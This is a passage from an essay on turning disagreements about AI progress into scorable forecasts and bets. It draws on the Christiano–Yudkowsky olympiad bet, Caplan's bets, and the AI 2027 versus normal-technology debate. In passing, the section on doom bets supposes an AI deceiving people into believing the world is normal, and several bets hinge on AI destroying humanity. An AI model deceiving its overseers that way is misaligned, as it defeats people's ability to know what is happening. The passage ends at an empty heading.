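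The same calculation works for the IMO bet. Christiano gave the gold medal an 8% chance and thought it would raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. For his estimates to be consistent, not seeing a gold medal had to lower that probability to about 28%. He could therefore expect to learn about 0.011 bits from the result, a little over 1% of what he would learn by finding out whether takeoff would be abrupt.

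The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, points out that an event that would completely change someone's mind still has little value if they are almost sure it won't happen. People with very low estimates can't expect large changes, because their possible future estimates must average out to their present one. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise their estimate to 1%.

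Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms rather than percentage points to measure how far a person's estimate would move, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%. There is also a theoretical reason, which is that for some decision the value of new information equals the KL between the old belief and the new one. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) proved in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* that no such decision exists for an ordinary distance between the two beliefs.

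People's estimates often fail to average out in this way. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes an expert who first gives U a probability of about 10%, then estimates how likely a related event is and how likely U would be with and without it. Together, these later estimates imply a probability of 13% for U. The expert has therefore learned something about U by working through the question, before knowing whether the related event will happen.

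The *value of discrimination* (VOD) applies to two people. It measures how much closer together they should expect their estimates of U to be after they learn whether C happened. If D(a, b) is the sum of KL(a, b) and KL(b, a), then:

VOD = D now − (P(C) × D if C + P(not C) × D if not C)

The two people usually disagree about P(C), so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. Suppose Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and Bob gives it a 1% chance. Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% whether or not AGI arrives. Bob puts the risk at 60% if it arrives and 0.4% if it doesn't, so his overall estimate is 1%. Their disagreement is now 4.3 bits. It would disappear if AGI arrived and grow to 5.1 bits if it didn't. The geometric mean of 99-to-1 and 1-to-99 odds is even odds, so the average future disagreement is about 2.5 bits and the value of discrimination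 is 1.7 bits.

But neither Alice nor Bob believes that the chance of AGI is 50%. Alice is almost certain that the disagreement will disappear, and Bob is almost certain that it will grow. The question also has no value of information for Alice, who would keep her 60% in either case, so only Bob would change his estimate. And despite its name, the value of discrimination doesn't measure how well a question shows whose model is better. It is negative for an event that would increase two people's disagreement, even if it gave strong evidence for one of their models. Two people who want to know whose forecasts to trust should use the likelihood ratio, and then check separately that each of them would change their estimate of U.

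### Experiments on which rival models disagree

Scientists face the same choice when several models fit the existing data. In 1967 the statisticians George Box and William Hill proposed choosing the experiment that should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is right. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, used a simpler version of this idea to compare nine computer models of how people recognise handwritten digits. Ordinary digits can't show which model works most like human vision, because the models mostly agree about them. The researchers therefore started with random noise and adjusted it until one model classified the image as, for example, a 7 and not a 3, while another classified it as a 3 and not a 7. They showed 720 such images and 100 ordinary ones to 30 people. A person's answer could match at most one of the two models. Many of the images looked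 meaningless to people, which counted against both models.

Forecasts have the same limitation. A gold medal favours a forecast of 16% over one of 8%, but that doesn't make 16% a good forecast. One reader of Christiano's post gave 30%, which would score better than both.

### How far to trust the winner

Taking the arithmetic literally, Christiano first wrote that people who had been giving his forecasts and Yudkowsky's equal weight should give Yudkowsky's twice as much weight as his if an AI won a gold medal. If no AI won gold, they should give his forecasts 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky's.

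A commenter checked this by giving each man 1,000 units of imaginary money. Christiano stakes 333 of his against 37 of Yudkowsky's. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky has 1,333 and Christiano has 667, a ratio of 2 to 1. If not, Christiano has 1,037 and Yudkowsky has 963, a ratio of about 1.08 to 1. If the odds instead matched a 12% chance, halfway between the two forecasts, Yudkowsky would stake 45 and the second ratio would be the 1.1 that Christiano gave.

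Another commenter thought that doubling was far too much. He would multiply Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 after a gold medal, and Christiano's by about 1.005 otherwise, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. He also wanted to use more detail than a yes or no, such as counting a win in 2022 for more than a win in 2025.

Christiano replied that his numbers were right for two forecasters whom people judge only by their forecasts, but that there were good reasons to update less. People already had other evidence about him and Yudkowsky, and it was not independent of this bet. The bet also compared a few hours of thinking by each of them, while people wanted to know whose model was right. He moved the passage about weights to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as advice.

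Both sets of numbers can be right because they measure different things. The likelihood ratio of 2 compares the two forecasts, 16% and 8%. A comparison of the models themselves also depends on how reliably each man worked out what his own model implied. Suppose each had a three-in-four chance of getting it right, and that otherwise more thought would have led him to the other's number. Then the gold medal has an average probability of 14% under Yudkowsky's model and 10% under Christiano's, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4. It would fall to the commenter's 1.05 only if each man's chance of reading his own model correctly were about 54%.

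That seems too pessimistic, but the numbers were unstable. Christiano recalled on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had said less than 4% early in the conversation, before he looked at actual problems and medal cutoffs. If he had stopped at 4%, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits from a gold medal instead of one. Yudkowsky spent less time on his figure and said he would have to think more before he was confident how far above 16% to go. An update between the two proposals is easier to defend than either of them. Christiano thought that events seldom falsify a worldview and usually leave it "modestly undermined".

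### Questions that overlap

Since one question shows so little, Christiano wished for a bigger portfolio of bets. In the 2021 discussion that Christiano and colleagues published, Cotra had suggested taking a set of AI performance measures and betting on whether more than a certain number would rise above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed that his disagreement with Christiano would be more visible across many measures, but doubted they could settle on terms.

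The estimates of 87 or 106 questions assume that each question brings separate evidence, which often isn't true. Suppose the legal department approves Tom's release within three weeks and the release then ships by March. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios, 70/10 and 80/25, gives odds of 22 to 1 in favour of Tom's model. But Mira doubted the March date mainly because she expected a slow approval. After a quick one, she might have raised her estimate for March to 85%, and Tom might have raised his to 90%. The second ratio would then be only 90/85, and the two outcomes together would favour Tom's model by about 7.4 to 1.

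Before counting a second outcome as further evidence, each person should say what probability they would give it if they already knew the first. The same applies to a set of AI measures, because one new design that improves ten of them at once is closer to one surprise than to ten.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call pieces of information substitutes when each is worth less to someone who already has the others, and complements when each is worth more. For example, Tom and Mira might each give a 50% chance that sales will rise and a 50% chance that the price will rise, so neither outcome alone favours either of them. But if Tom is 90% sure that sales and the price will move in the same direction and Mira gives that only a 10% chance, the two outcomes together will favour one of them by 9 to 1.

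Whether two questions overlap can also depend on who is answering. *The promise of conditional forecasting* gives the example of Arjun, who thinks a government's general competence explains how it handles every crisis, and Bernice, who thinks different crises test different abilities. Once Arjun knows how the first crisis went, a question about a second is nearly redundant for him, but for Bernice it may be just as important as the first. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask their participants how they would respond to several events together, so the values of their questions can't simply be added up.

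## How to word the outcome so that both sides accept the verdict

A quick legal approval favours Tom's model by 7 to 1 only if Tom and Mira agree that it was quick. Suppose the lawyers write after two weeks that they will approve the release once the programmers change the privacy notice, then sign the form in week five. Tom says the approval took two weeks, and Mira says it took five. Both are being honest, but they disagree because they never settled what counts as approval.

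They could have avoided this by writing down six things in advance:

- the event: the lawyers sign the approval form
- the threshold: no more than 21 days after the programmers submit the release
- the date for judging the question: 31 March
- the source of the verdict: the dates on the form
- the judge: a colleague from another team
- unclear cases: approval of only part of the release doesn't count, and if the programmers submit nothing, the question is void.

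A bet between Caplan, the economist behind the Ideological Turing Test, and Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has all six. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, and Caplan doubts that it will do so soon. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan calls this description "vague poetry" before giving the exact terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year up to 2044, real world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The bet is on actual output, not the official figure, so AI-run factories in outer space would count even if statisticians left them out. Caplan is the judge, and he has named substitutes in case either man dies.

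One reader joked about output reaching 3.99 times its 2024 level, in which case Caplan would win even though the world would be much more like the one Karnofsky had imagined. Any single threshold allows near misses like this. Two people who want to learn from the result can give probabilities for several thresholds, such as two, three and four times, so that a result of 3.99 still counts in favor of whoever expected more growth.

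### The machine translation scenario

In the 2021 discussion, Christiano said he would be surprised if a newcomer to machine translation matched the best existing result with a tenth of the computing power. Yudkowsky tested this by inventing a news story in which DeepMind releases a translation program in 2023 that is good enough for people to read foreign novels or text with a contractor in Indonesia. He wanted to see what Christiano would ask about the story before admitting surprise.

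Christiano first asked how good Google's own translation was by then, whether the new program was expensive, and whether it was better only on long texts. He wasn't sure anybody was working on long texts, so a big improvement there might only mean that DeepMind was the first to try. Live chat was a fairer test because other companies already wanted to do it well.

Yudkowsky then added a graph on which DeepMind's program reached the previous best result with 12 times less compute "for inference training". That phrase mistakenly combined training compute, which a company uses to build a model, with inference compute, which it uses each time the model runs. Christiano meant training, but a judge who had only the original claim could have picked either one.

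The baseline was also unclear, as Yudkowsky intended. In his story, the older result was a year out of date, and the new program used an extra technique that the older one lacked. He had already remarked that papers claim tenfold savings all the time, typically over the best results from two years earlier. Christiano wanted to compare the new program with the work of rivals at the same time who had not had the new idea.

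The choice of baseline matters even in the paper that Christiano used as his example. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, lists the compute used to train earlier translation systems. For English to German, the smaller of its two transformers used about a third as much compute as the earlier system that used the least, and a sixth as much as the best earlier single model. It used about 1/23 as much as the ensemble (a group of models that translate together) with the best earlier result, and 1/55 as much as another ensemble. None of these comparisons gives the hundredfold saving that Christiano read from the paper. However, the transformer scored higher than all the older systems, so matching their scores might have taken less compute.

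For English to French, the paper gives two scores for its larger model, 41.8 in the table of results and 41.0 in the text. The best earlier ensemble had scored 41.29. If 41.8 is right, the transformer beat that ensemble with about 1/52 of the compute. If 41.0 is right, the ensemble scored higher, and the best system the transformer did beat had used only five times as much compute. A claim of a tenfold saving in training compute could therefore pass or fail depending on which score is used.

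Even when the rival design is fixed, the compute saved depends on how good a result the models have to reach. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older design, to predict text. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. For models as large as those of 2017, the researchers estimated that LSTMs would need about 77 times as much.

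Yudkowsky's last worry was that nobody would publish the figures for an expensive model, and this has turned out to be a serious problem. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that training compute is among the things AI companies disclose least. One company, AI21 Labs, published its figure in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, American developers have not directly reported training compute in recent years. Outsiders estimate it from the hardware or from the number of operations that training requires. If they can do neither, they infer it from how well the model performs. This last method is useless for this question, because a model that did unusually well with little compute would look like one that had used a lot.

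Christiano and Yudkowsky never wrote a final version, but their answers point to something like this:

> During 2023, DeepMind will publish an English–German translation model that scores at least as high, on the same test, as the best result any other group had published by the end of 2022, and that took at most a tenth as much compute to train as the system behind that result.

A translation researcher both men trust could judge this by the middle of 2024, using published training figures or an estimate based on hardware and training time. DeepMind could use any technique it liked. If the judge couldn't tell whether the figure was above or below a tenth, the question would be void.

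Voiding a question is fair to both sides, but it wastes the work of finding the question, and here voiding would be most likely for expensive models, which matter most. Joshua Fox and the economist Robin Hanson tried to make voiding less likely in their bet on whether the first AI to surpass humans will be copied from human brains. Fox writes in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that the bet is void if its terms come to make little sense, but that both men "intend to tolerate modest levels of ambiguity". They later described two extremes, an exact copy of one person's brain connections and the kind of general algorithm that appears in AI journals, so the judge only has to decide which one the real AI is closer to.

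The new wording is easier to judge, but Yudkowsky is less inclined to expect the outcome it describes. He thinks old methods stop improving however much compute people give them, so he mainly expects new results that those methods couldn't reach even with ten times the compute. He said he would be more surprised to see a new method match an old result with a tenth of the compute. Christiano agreed that this second kind of jump was much harder, and that for the next few years the first kind might be likely and the second unlikely. Both people need to give their probabilities again after each rewrite, because they may no longer disagree.

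### Benchmarks that a model can pass without the ability

In the discussion published by Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky expected scores on standard tests to keep following their trends, partly because developers aim at the tests. By Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target, so he and Christiano could predict the same score while disagreeing about what the model would be able to do.

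A model may also have seen the test during training. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. For translation, it would be safer to specify that bilingual readers will compare the programs' translations of documents written after training ended, without knowing which program produced which. Yudkowsky thought that people's own sense of a system's intelligence would be harder to fool than a benchmark, but also much harder to measure and bet on. Using new documents makes it less likely that a model has seen the test, but the readers' opinions can still differ.

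### Conditions that decide the question by accident

If Tom predicts that the first version will ship before the spring conference, he may win or lose because the organisers move the conference. Christiano and Yudkowsky had a similar problem when they asked whether a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world economy grew by 7% a year, because Yudkowsky's answer depended mostly on his view of the growth.

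Leaving a condition out can cause trouble too. Karnofsky wanted his bet to capture the idea that things will get extremely crazy "due to AI", but the terms don't require AI to be the cause. He would win if a nuclear war halved world output. Requiring AI to be the cause would rule this out, but then Caplan might have to decide how much of a boom or a collapse was due to AI, which is harder than measuring its size. A nuclear war may be unlikely enough to ignore. To check, each person can list the ways the outcome could happen without the cause they care about and estimate how likely those are. If these account for much of the probability either person gives the outcome, they should change the wording.

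### Outcomes that come too late

Yudkowsky couldn't collect on a bet that AI will destroy the world if he won, so when he and Caplan made one in early 2017, Caplan, the doubter, paid first. Caplan reports in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he gave Yudkowsky $100. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth. If everything looks normal, neither man can argue that they are living in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them.

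If Yudkowsky had no other way to get $100, he would break even at a 50% chance of doom, because he would then have an even chance of repaying twice what he received. But suppose he could borrow $100 at an interest rate of r above inflation. With either the bet or the loan, he gets $100 now and pays nothing back if the world ends. If it survives, he owes:

- $200 under the bet
- $100 × (1 + r)^13 under the loan.

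The two amounts are equal when r is about 5.5%. If he can borrow for less than that, the loan is better, whether he thinks the chance of doom is 1% or 99%. Caplan saw this from his side too, and called the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

The post *How can I bet on short timelines* rejects such bets for this reason. Its author put the chance of reaching a "point of no return" by 2030 at about 50%. It adds that the author already had enough money and needed knowledge and help. It proposes a trade in which people who expect AI later act for five years as if it were coming soon, and the author then acts on their view. This avoids the problem with money, but it would be hard to judge whether anyone had kept the agreement.

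The odds of a bet can reveal little about what the bettors believe, as a larger bet shows. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), Grilo describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay Grilo €20,000, adjusted for inflation, which is like borrowing at about 21% a year above inflation. Commenters said Colbourn would do better with an ordinary loan. He replied that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% and carried other risks. But his main reason for betting was to show how seriously he took the danger. Grilo calculated that Colbourn should expect to lose a little money, given Colbourn's own estimate of when humanity would die out.

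Grilo also had to trust that Colbourn would pay. Colbourn had heard that a contract using his house as security probably wouldn't be enforceable. He could have left the €20,000 with a third party, but then he would have had less money to use before the end, and having that money was the purpose of being paid first.

Caplan (2026) says in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met anyone who claimed to be doing so. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make a related argument about whole markets. If investors expected AI to kill everyone or make everyone rich within ten years, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates would be higher. Both arguments are weaker when applied to individuals. Banks seldom lend much more than a borrower could repay by selling what they own, and someone who wants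 to prevent a catastrophe may not want to spend years of income on enjoying themselves. An investor who bets on higher interest rates will be paid in time only if other people become worried before the catastrophe.

Two people who want to compare their models usually do better to pick an outcome that will be known sooner. Fox suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and know more. Such a bet could pay out soon enough, although it would test a forecast of opinion rather than of the event.

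### When to put money on it

Tom and Mira don't need to bet on the legal approval, because the probabilities they have given, 70% and 10%, are enough to calculate the likelihood ratio. If they had only bet $20 at even odds, their colleagues would know that Tom's figure was probably above 50% and Mira's below it, but not by how much. Similarly, the stakes of $5,000 and $1,000 suggest that Karnofsky gives his side at least a one-in-six chance and that Caplan gives it less, but Karnofsky's probability could be 20% or 90%.

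Money is more useful when people might otherwise forget the forecast or refuse to admit they were wrong. Yudkowsky considered putting his $6,000 retirement account into investments that Christiano or the researcher Carl Shulman recommended, so that his brain would "actually track the results" of their way of thinking. Caplan and Karnofsky agreed that the loser must pay and publicly concede within three months of a clear result. Stating probabilities in public can provide some of the same commitment.

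But a $500 bet might be a month's savings for Mira and a small expense for Tom, so she could refuse it even if she were confident. A long bet also ties up money or depends on trust. If the stakes are large enough, someone may even try to bring about the outcome. One of Fox's readers warned of this with bets on disasters, though others replied that financial markets already create such incentives.

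Money also gives both sides a reason to argue about wording. If world output peaks at 3.99 times its 2024 level, Caplan, who judges his own bet, will have to decide whether the true figure might plausibly have been four. He would lose $5,000 by saying yes and gain $1,000 by saying no. If he and Karnofsky had only exchanged probabilities, he could say that output had just missed the threshold and that Karnofsky had been mostly right.

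## When two different views predict the same near future

In July 2025, a few people with opposing views of AI spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the next few years. To everyone's surprise, they found none. One had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress speeds up dramatically once AI can do AI research. Another was Sayash Kapoor, who argues with Arvind Narayanan that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually, like those of electricity and the internet.

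CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop on automating AI research. Its report on the workshop describes two readings of the fact that leading AI companies increasingly use AI in their own research. Some observers think this shows that AI will eventually do all of the research. Others see it as a mundane extension of the software researchers already used.

The two groups later listed what they agreed on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Both thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Both expected AI to remain a fairly normal technology until it could do virtually everything the best humans can. The *AI 2027* group thought AI would probably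 reach that point within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it to any time soon.

The two sides expected the same benchmark scores but planned to draw different conclusions from them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that an AI can get a superhuman score on a programming test and still be unable to replace programmers. The *AI 2027* group agrees that scores overstate usefulness, but by less, and treats some of the tests as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the group's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks that the other side's estimates of what AI can't do will then no longer matter. Until then, the two views imply much the same forecasts.

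### When both sides claim the same trend

Yudkowsky and Christiano had a similar problem in 2021. In the discussion published by Christiano and colleagues, Cotra suggested betting on whether a set of AI performance measures would rise above their trends, and Yudkowsky imagined how the negotiation would go. He would point out that AI has been taking less and less time to go from human level at a task to far above it. Christiano would call this a fine trend and offer to bet that it will continue. Yudkowsky would protest, "No that is MY trend", and say that Christiano has to predict that the time will stay constant. Christiano would laugh and say that he is allowed to follow trends like any good forecaster, so they would fail to bet.

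Yudkowsky thought that he and Christiano would then each accuse the other of not following his own theory. He would say that Christiano, without seeing the data, would have predicted fewer broken trends. Christiano would say that Yudkowsky should be predicting more sudden jumps. Both complaints could be fair, because people who have seen the data no longer forecast from their theories alone, and relying on the same data brings their forecasts closer together. Suppose that sales have been growing by 30% a year, and that Tom's theory alone implies 50% growth while Mira's implies 10%. If they both give the trend nine-tenths of the weight and their own theory one-tenth, Tom will forecast 32% and Mira 28%, a gap of four points instead of 40.

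To get round this, Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano forecast a measure knowing only its values for two years, such as 2010 and 2011. They would have to rely more on their theories, and they could check their forecasts immediately because the later years had already happened. He admitted that they would also have to know little about the field, or they would remember what happened.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a disagreement about the mathematical olympiad, but Christiano was the one who thought the outcome very unlikely. In a footnote to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he explains that they also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could make some surprising predictions too. They found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days".

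### Different models with the same predictions

*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes divergence, a difference between two people's judgments, from misalignment, a difference between the mental pictures behind those judgments. The paper gives the example of Galileo, who thought the planets went round the sun, and Pope Urban VIII, who thought everything went round the Earth. The early sun-centred and earth-centred systems gave very similar positions for the planets. Anyone who had asked both men whether there would be an eclipse on a certain date would have concluded that they agreed about the solar system.

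More observations of the same kind often didn't settle the disagreement. The stars look the same size all year. Believers in an earth-centred system expected this because they thought the stars were always the same distance from us. Believers in a sun-centred system expected it too, because they thought the stars were so far away that the Earth's movement made no visible difference.

Through a telescope, Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, as the moon does. In the traditional earth-centred system, Venus always stays roughly between us and the sun, so it should never look nearly full. The phases ruled out that system, but not Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the Earth, because it produces the same phases. Still, astronomers learned more from this new kind of observation than they could have from another century of recording where the planets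 were. Forecasters who agree about where every familiar graph is going may likewise need to ask about something that nobody has been measuring.

The same problem arises when people compare dates. *A Sketch of Good Communication* points out that two people can each give a 50% chance of human-level AI by the same year and still recommend contradictory ways of making AI safe, because their reasons for choosing that year have nothing in common. The essay recommends that people spend an hour or two explaining their models to each other before trying to change each other's minds. It adds that agreement between very different models is some evidence that the answer is right. That is true if people reached the answer independently. If Tom and Mira both forecast growth of about 30% because they looked at the same graph, their agreement adds little to the evidence from the graph.

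### What makes people say they disagree

How much people feel they disagree is only loosely related to the gap between their probabilities. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo asked 238 American adults to rate three statements about science, religion, politics or morality from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). For each statement, participants then saw ratings from four people the researchers had invented, one from each quarter of the scale, and said how much they agreed or disagreed with each of these 12 people.

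The researchers tested how well several statistical models predicted answers they hadn't been fitted to. The best model used the gap between the two ratings, whether they were on opposite sides of 50, how extreme the participant's own rating was, and whether the other person was more extreme on the same side. The scores below show, on a logarithmic scale, how much worse the simpler models did.

| What the model used | How much worse than the best model |
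|---|---|
| Only whether the two ratings were on opposite sides of 50 | 756 |
| That and the size of the gap | 161 |
| Both of these and how extreme the participant's own rating was | 14 |

The size of the gap clearly matters, but how extreme the participant's own view is also matters a lot. Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo (2024), in *Are Disagreements Just Differences in Beliefs?*, had found the same pattern in a smaller experiment with 60 people, six issues and 18 invented characters. People with extreme views reported more disagreement for a given gap, at least when the gap was large. When two characters' views were equally far from a participant's own in opposite directions, the participant reported more disagreement with the character closer to the middle. In a second experiment, also with 60 people, the disagreement people reported helped predict whether they would see the other person as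 cold, incompetent or biased, even after the researchers accounted for the gap.

So a strong feeling of disagreement is a poor reason to expect a useful contrastive prediction, and two people should compare numbers before assuming they have one. The experiments don't show that people can sense a difference between underlying models like the one in the astronomy example. Each participant saw only one belief from each character, and the researchers called for studies of how people react to someone's whole worldview.

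### Betting against a whole list

The search can also fail because one person's forecasts are much more definite than the other's. Suppose Tom's plan for the company's next product has ten milestones, and he gives each a 90% chance of happening on time. Mira thinks projects go wrong in ways nobody foresees, so she gives each milestone 70%. If Tom asks her to name a milestone they will miss, she can't, because she thinks each one will probably happen on time. But she expects them to miss about three of the ten, while Tom expects them to miss one.

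They can therefore bet on the number of milestones that happen on time. If the milestones are independent, the probabilities are:

| On time | Tom | Mira | Whose model the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 3% | Tom's, by 12 to 1 |
| 9 | 39% | 12% | Tom's, by 3.2 to 1 |
| 8 | 19% | 23% | Mira's, by 1.2 to 1 |
| 7 | 6% | 27% | Mira's, by 4.6 to 1 |
| 6 | 1% | 20% | Mira's, by 18 to 1 |

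Mira has to give her 70% in advance. Otherwise, she could cite a single missed milestone as proof that plans go wrong, even though Tom gave a 65% chance of missing at least one, and missing exactly one is evidence for his model. They should also give a probability for each possible number of missed milestones, because the milestones may not be independent. If a hiring freeze would delay all of them, Tom could sensibly give 90% to each one and almost 90% to all ten.

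Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who took part in the 2021 discussion, later said Yudkowsky had repeatedly proposed a bet of this kind. Christiano would list many things that smooth progress implied, and Yudkowsky would bet against the list as a whole, even if he had no strong opinion about any one item. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objected that only Christiano would be taking a risk, and that Yudkowsky would be judging him against a standard that existed only in Yudkowsky's head. Turner said he would think better of a formal proposal that scored both men. A figure like Mira's 70% would meet this objection, but Yudkowsky never gave one for a whole list.

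Christiano could have bet against other people's forecasts instead. Yudkowsky told Christiano and colleagues that he was interested in any question on which Christiano would bet against superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. If Christiano beat them, Yudkowsky would count it as evidence that Christiano's way of thinking worked, even if Yudkowsky had made no forecast himself. He wouldn't promise to side with the superforecasters, because they had been wrong about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Christiano was happy to bet on machine learning but didn't know whether superforecasters made public forecasts about it. Carl Shulman suggested an AI forecasting tournament on Metaculus, but they moved on before choosing any questions.

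Someone with the less definite view should expect to lose a little credit whenever nothing unusual happens. Yudkowsky recognised this on 24 September, when he said that a few years of announcements that somebody had spent 100 times more on computing power and got much better results would be business as usual and just what Christiano expected. His own view also "permits but does not mandate" occasional brilliant new techniques, so he had to give business as usual slightly less probability than Christiano did. If Christiano gave an ordinary year 95% and Yudkowsky gave it 85%, five ordinary years would favour Christiano's view by only 1.7 to 1, while a single surprising year would favour Yudkowsky's by 3 to 1. Quiet years would therefore provide some evidence, but too little for either man to notice without writing down the numbers.

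### Whether a critic has to name a case

Christiano had offered to bet on almost anything because he was tired of Yudkowsky saying that people like him get surprised by reality. He thought that anyone who called a way of reasoning "garbage empirically" should be willing to bet on something. If the two agreed about everything observable and differed only about advanced AI, that would be "fine and symmetrical", but then Yudkowsky couldn't say the evidence was on his side.

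Trying to put his criticism more mildly, Yudkowsky said that when he tried to use Christiano's style of reasoning, it fitted the past badly, and he couldn't see why it implied one thing and not another. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky should still be able to name a future case in which it would go wrong. Christiano could then either explain why that wasn't a valid use of the reasoning or accept the bet. Until they found such a case, Christiano would mostly ignore the claim that his reasoning failed in practice, though he didn't think Yudkowsky's argument depended on that claim.

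Turner was frustrated that people so rarely bet on the dangers of AI, and he had failed to agree on a bet with one of Yudkowsky's colleagues. He thought Yudkowsky's view implied either no near-term forecasts beyond the obvious ones or only general ones that were hard to bet on. He accepted that Yudkowsky had spent a long time looking for bets, but gave him no credit for it because he thought it was easy to appear to be trying.

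Bensinger answered that it can be easier to foresee where something will end up than how it will get there. A physicist could have worked out that people would one day send a probe to the moon without knowing when they would do it or what rockets would be like in five years. In Bensinger's account, Yudkowsky claimed no special insight into next year's AI, whereas Christiano claimed to know that the whole path would be fairly smooth. Bensinger also thought Yudkowsky had been more interested in understanding Christiano's view than in betting straight away, which Yudkowsky himself had called too ambitious.

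The underlying dispute was whether ordinary technology is relevant to AI at all. Christiano and Shulman used the history of other inventions as evidence about AI. Shulman argued that very large jumps are rare, even in computer science, so a theory that needs one just when AI reaches human level is less likely to be true. Yudkowsky compared them to observers at the dawn of humanity who measure how high different animals fly to estimate whether a species will ever leave the atmosphere. If Yudkowsky is right, he has no reason to expect his view to produce unusual forecasts about the next few years. Christiano does have a reason, because he thinks the same patterns will hold in the near future and in the final stages of AI development.

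Christiano's demand is fair when applied to a claim about a track record. "People who reason like this get surprised" is a forecast. It implies that if Christiano gives 90% to each of a hundred outcomes, clearly fewer than 90 will happen. Yudkowsky could have said roughly how many would fail without knowing which ones. Christiano was entitled to set the claim aside as long as Yudkowsky gave no number.

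The demand is less fair when the claim is about the end point. A model can imply a lot about 2040 and nothing unusual about next year without being empty, as Turner suggested. But the moon example supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. Physicists could trust their conclusion about the moon because the same laws had already predicted eclipses, tides and the paths of comets. Anyone who says the end of a process is predictable but its path isn't needs similar support. Yudkowsky found some in the evolution of human intelligence, but Christiano read that history differently, so it couldn't settle their disagreement.

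Yudkowsky's wrong guesses about programmers' pay and the cost of training would have made poor bets, but the two men discovered the errors by stating the guesses precisely. If two people wait to bet until they understand each other, either of them can put off giving probabilities forever, because there is no obvious point at which they understand each other well enough. They could instead agree to explain their models for two hours and then write down probabilities for ten questions, whether or not they feel ready.

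### What neither side can claim afterwards

If AI progress is steady for five years, and Christiano and Yudkowsky had given this about the same probability, neither can claim it as support for his own view. Christiano said in a later exchange that if they really did agree about the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't say at the end of them that the world had turned out as he predicted. Neither man can count the other's failure to name an outcome as a victory either, since both failed to name one.

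The same applies when a shared forecast turns out to be wrong. Both groups that wrote for Asterisk expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, so that forecast already looks too cautious. This counts against both groups, so it doesn't show which of them is right about what comes next.

Surprises are harder to deal with because each side can describe them in a way that fits its own view. Christiano predicted how he and Yudkowsky would argue about a case like AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games. Christiano would say that it wasn't above the trend for programs of its type if you traced the trend backwards. Yudkowsky would reply that nobody had been measuring that trend and that you can't invent one in retrospect. Christiano would answer that nobody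 had measured it because such programs had been worse than the traditional ones until about two years earlier. They could go on like this indefinitely, and neither should get credit for an explanation he thought of after the event.

Two people who make the same correct forecast can both claim credit against a third person who forecast something else. If Christiano and Yudkowsky each gave five years of steady progress a 90% chance, and a sceptic who thought AI was about to stall gave it 30%, that outcome would favour each of them over the sceptic by 3 to 1.

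## Two outcomes named in 2021 that have since been settled

Many of the outcomes Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed in 2021 concern an economy transformed by AI, and nobody can judge them yet. Two concern mathematics, and both have happened. AI models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The two men had agreed on terms only for the olympiad, so that result is much easier to interpret.

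### How the olympiad disagreement surfaced

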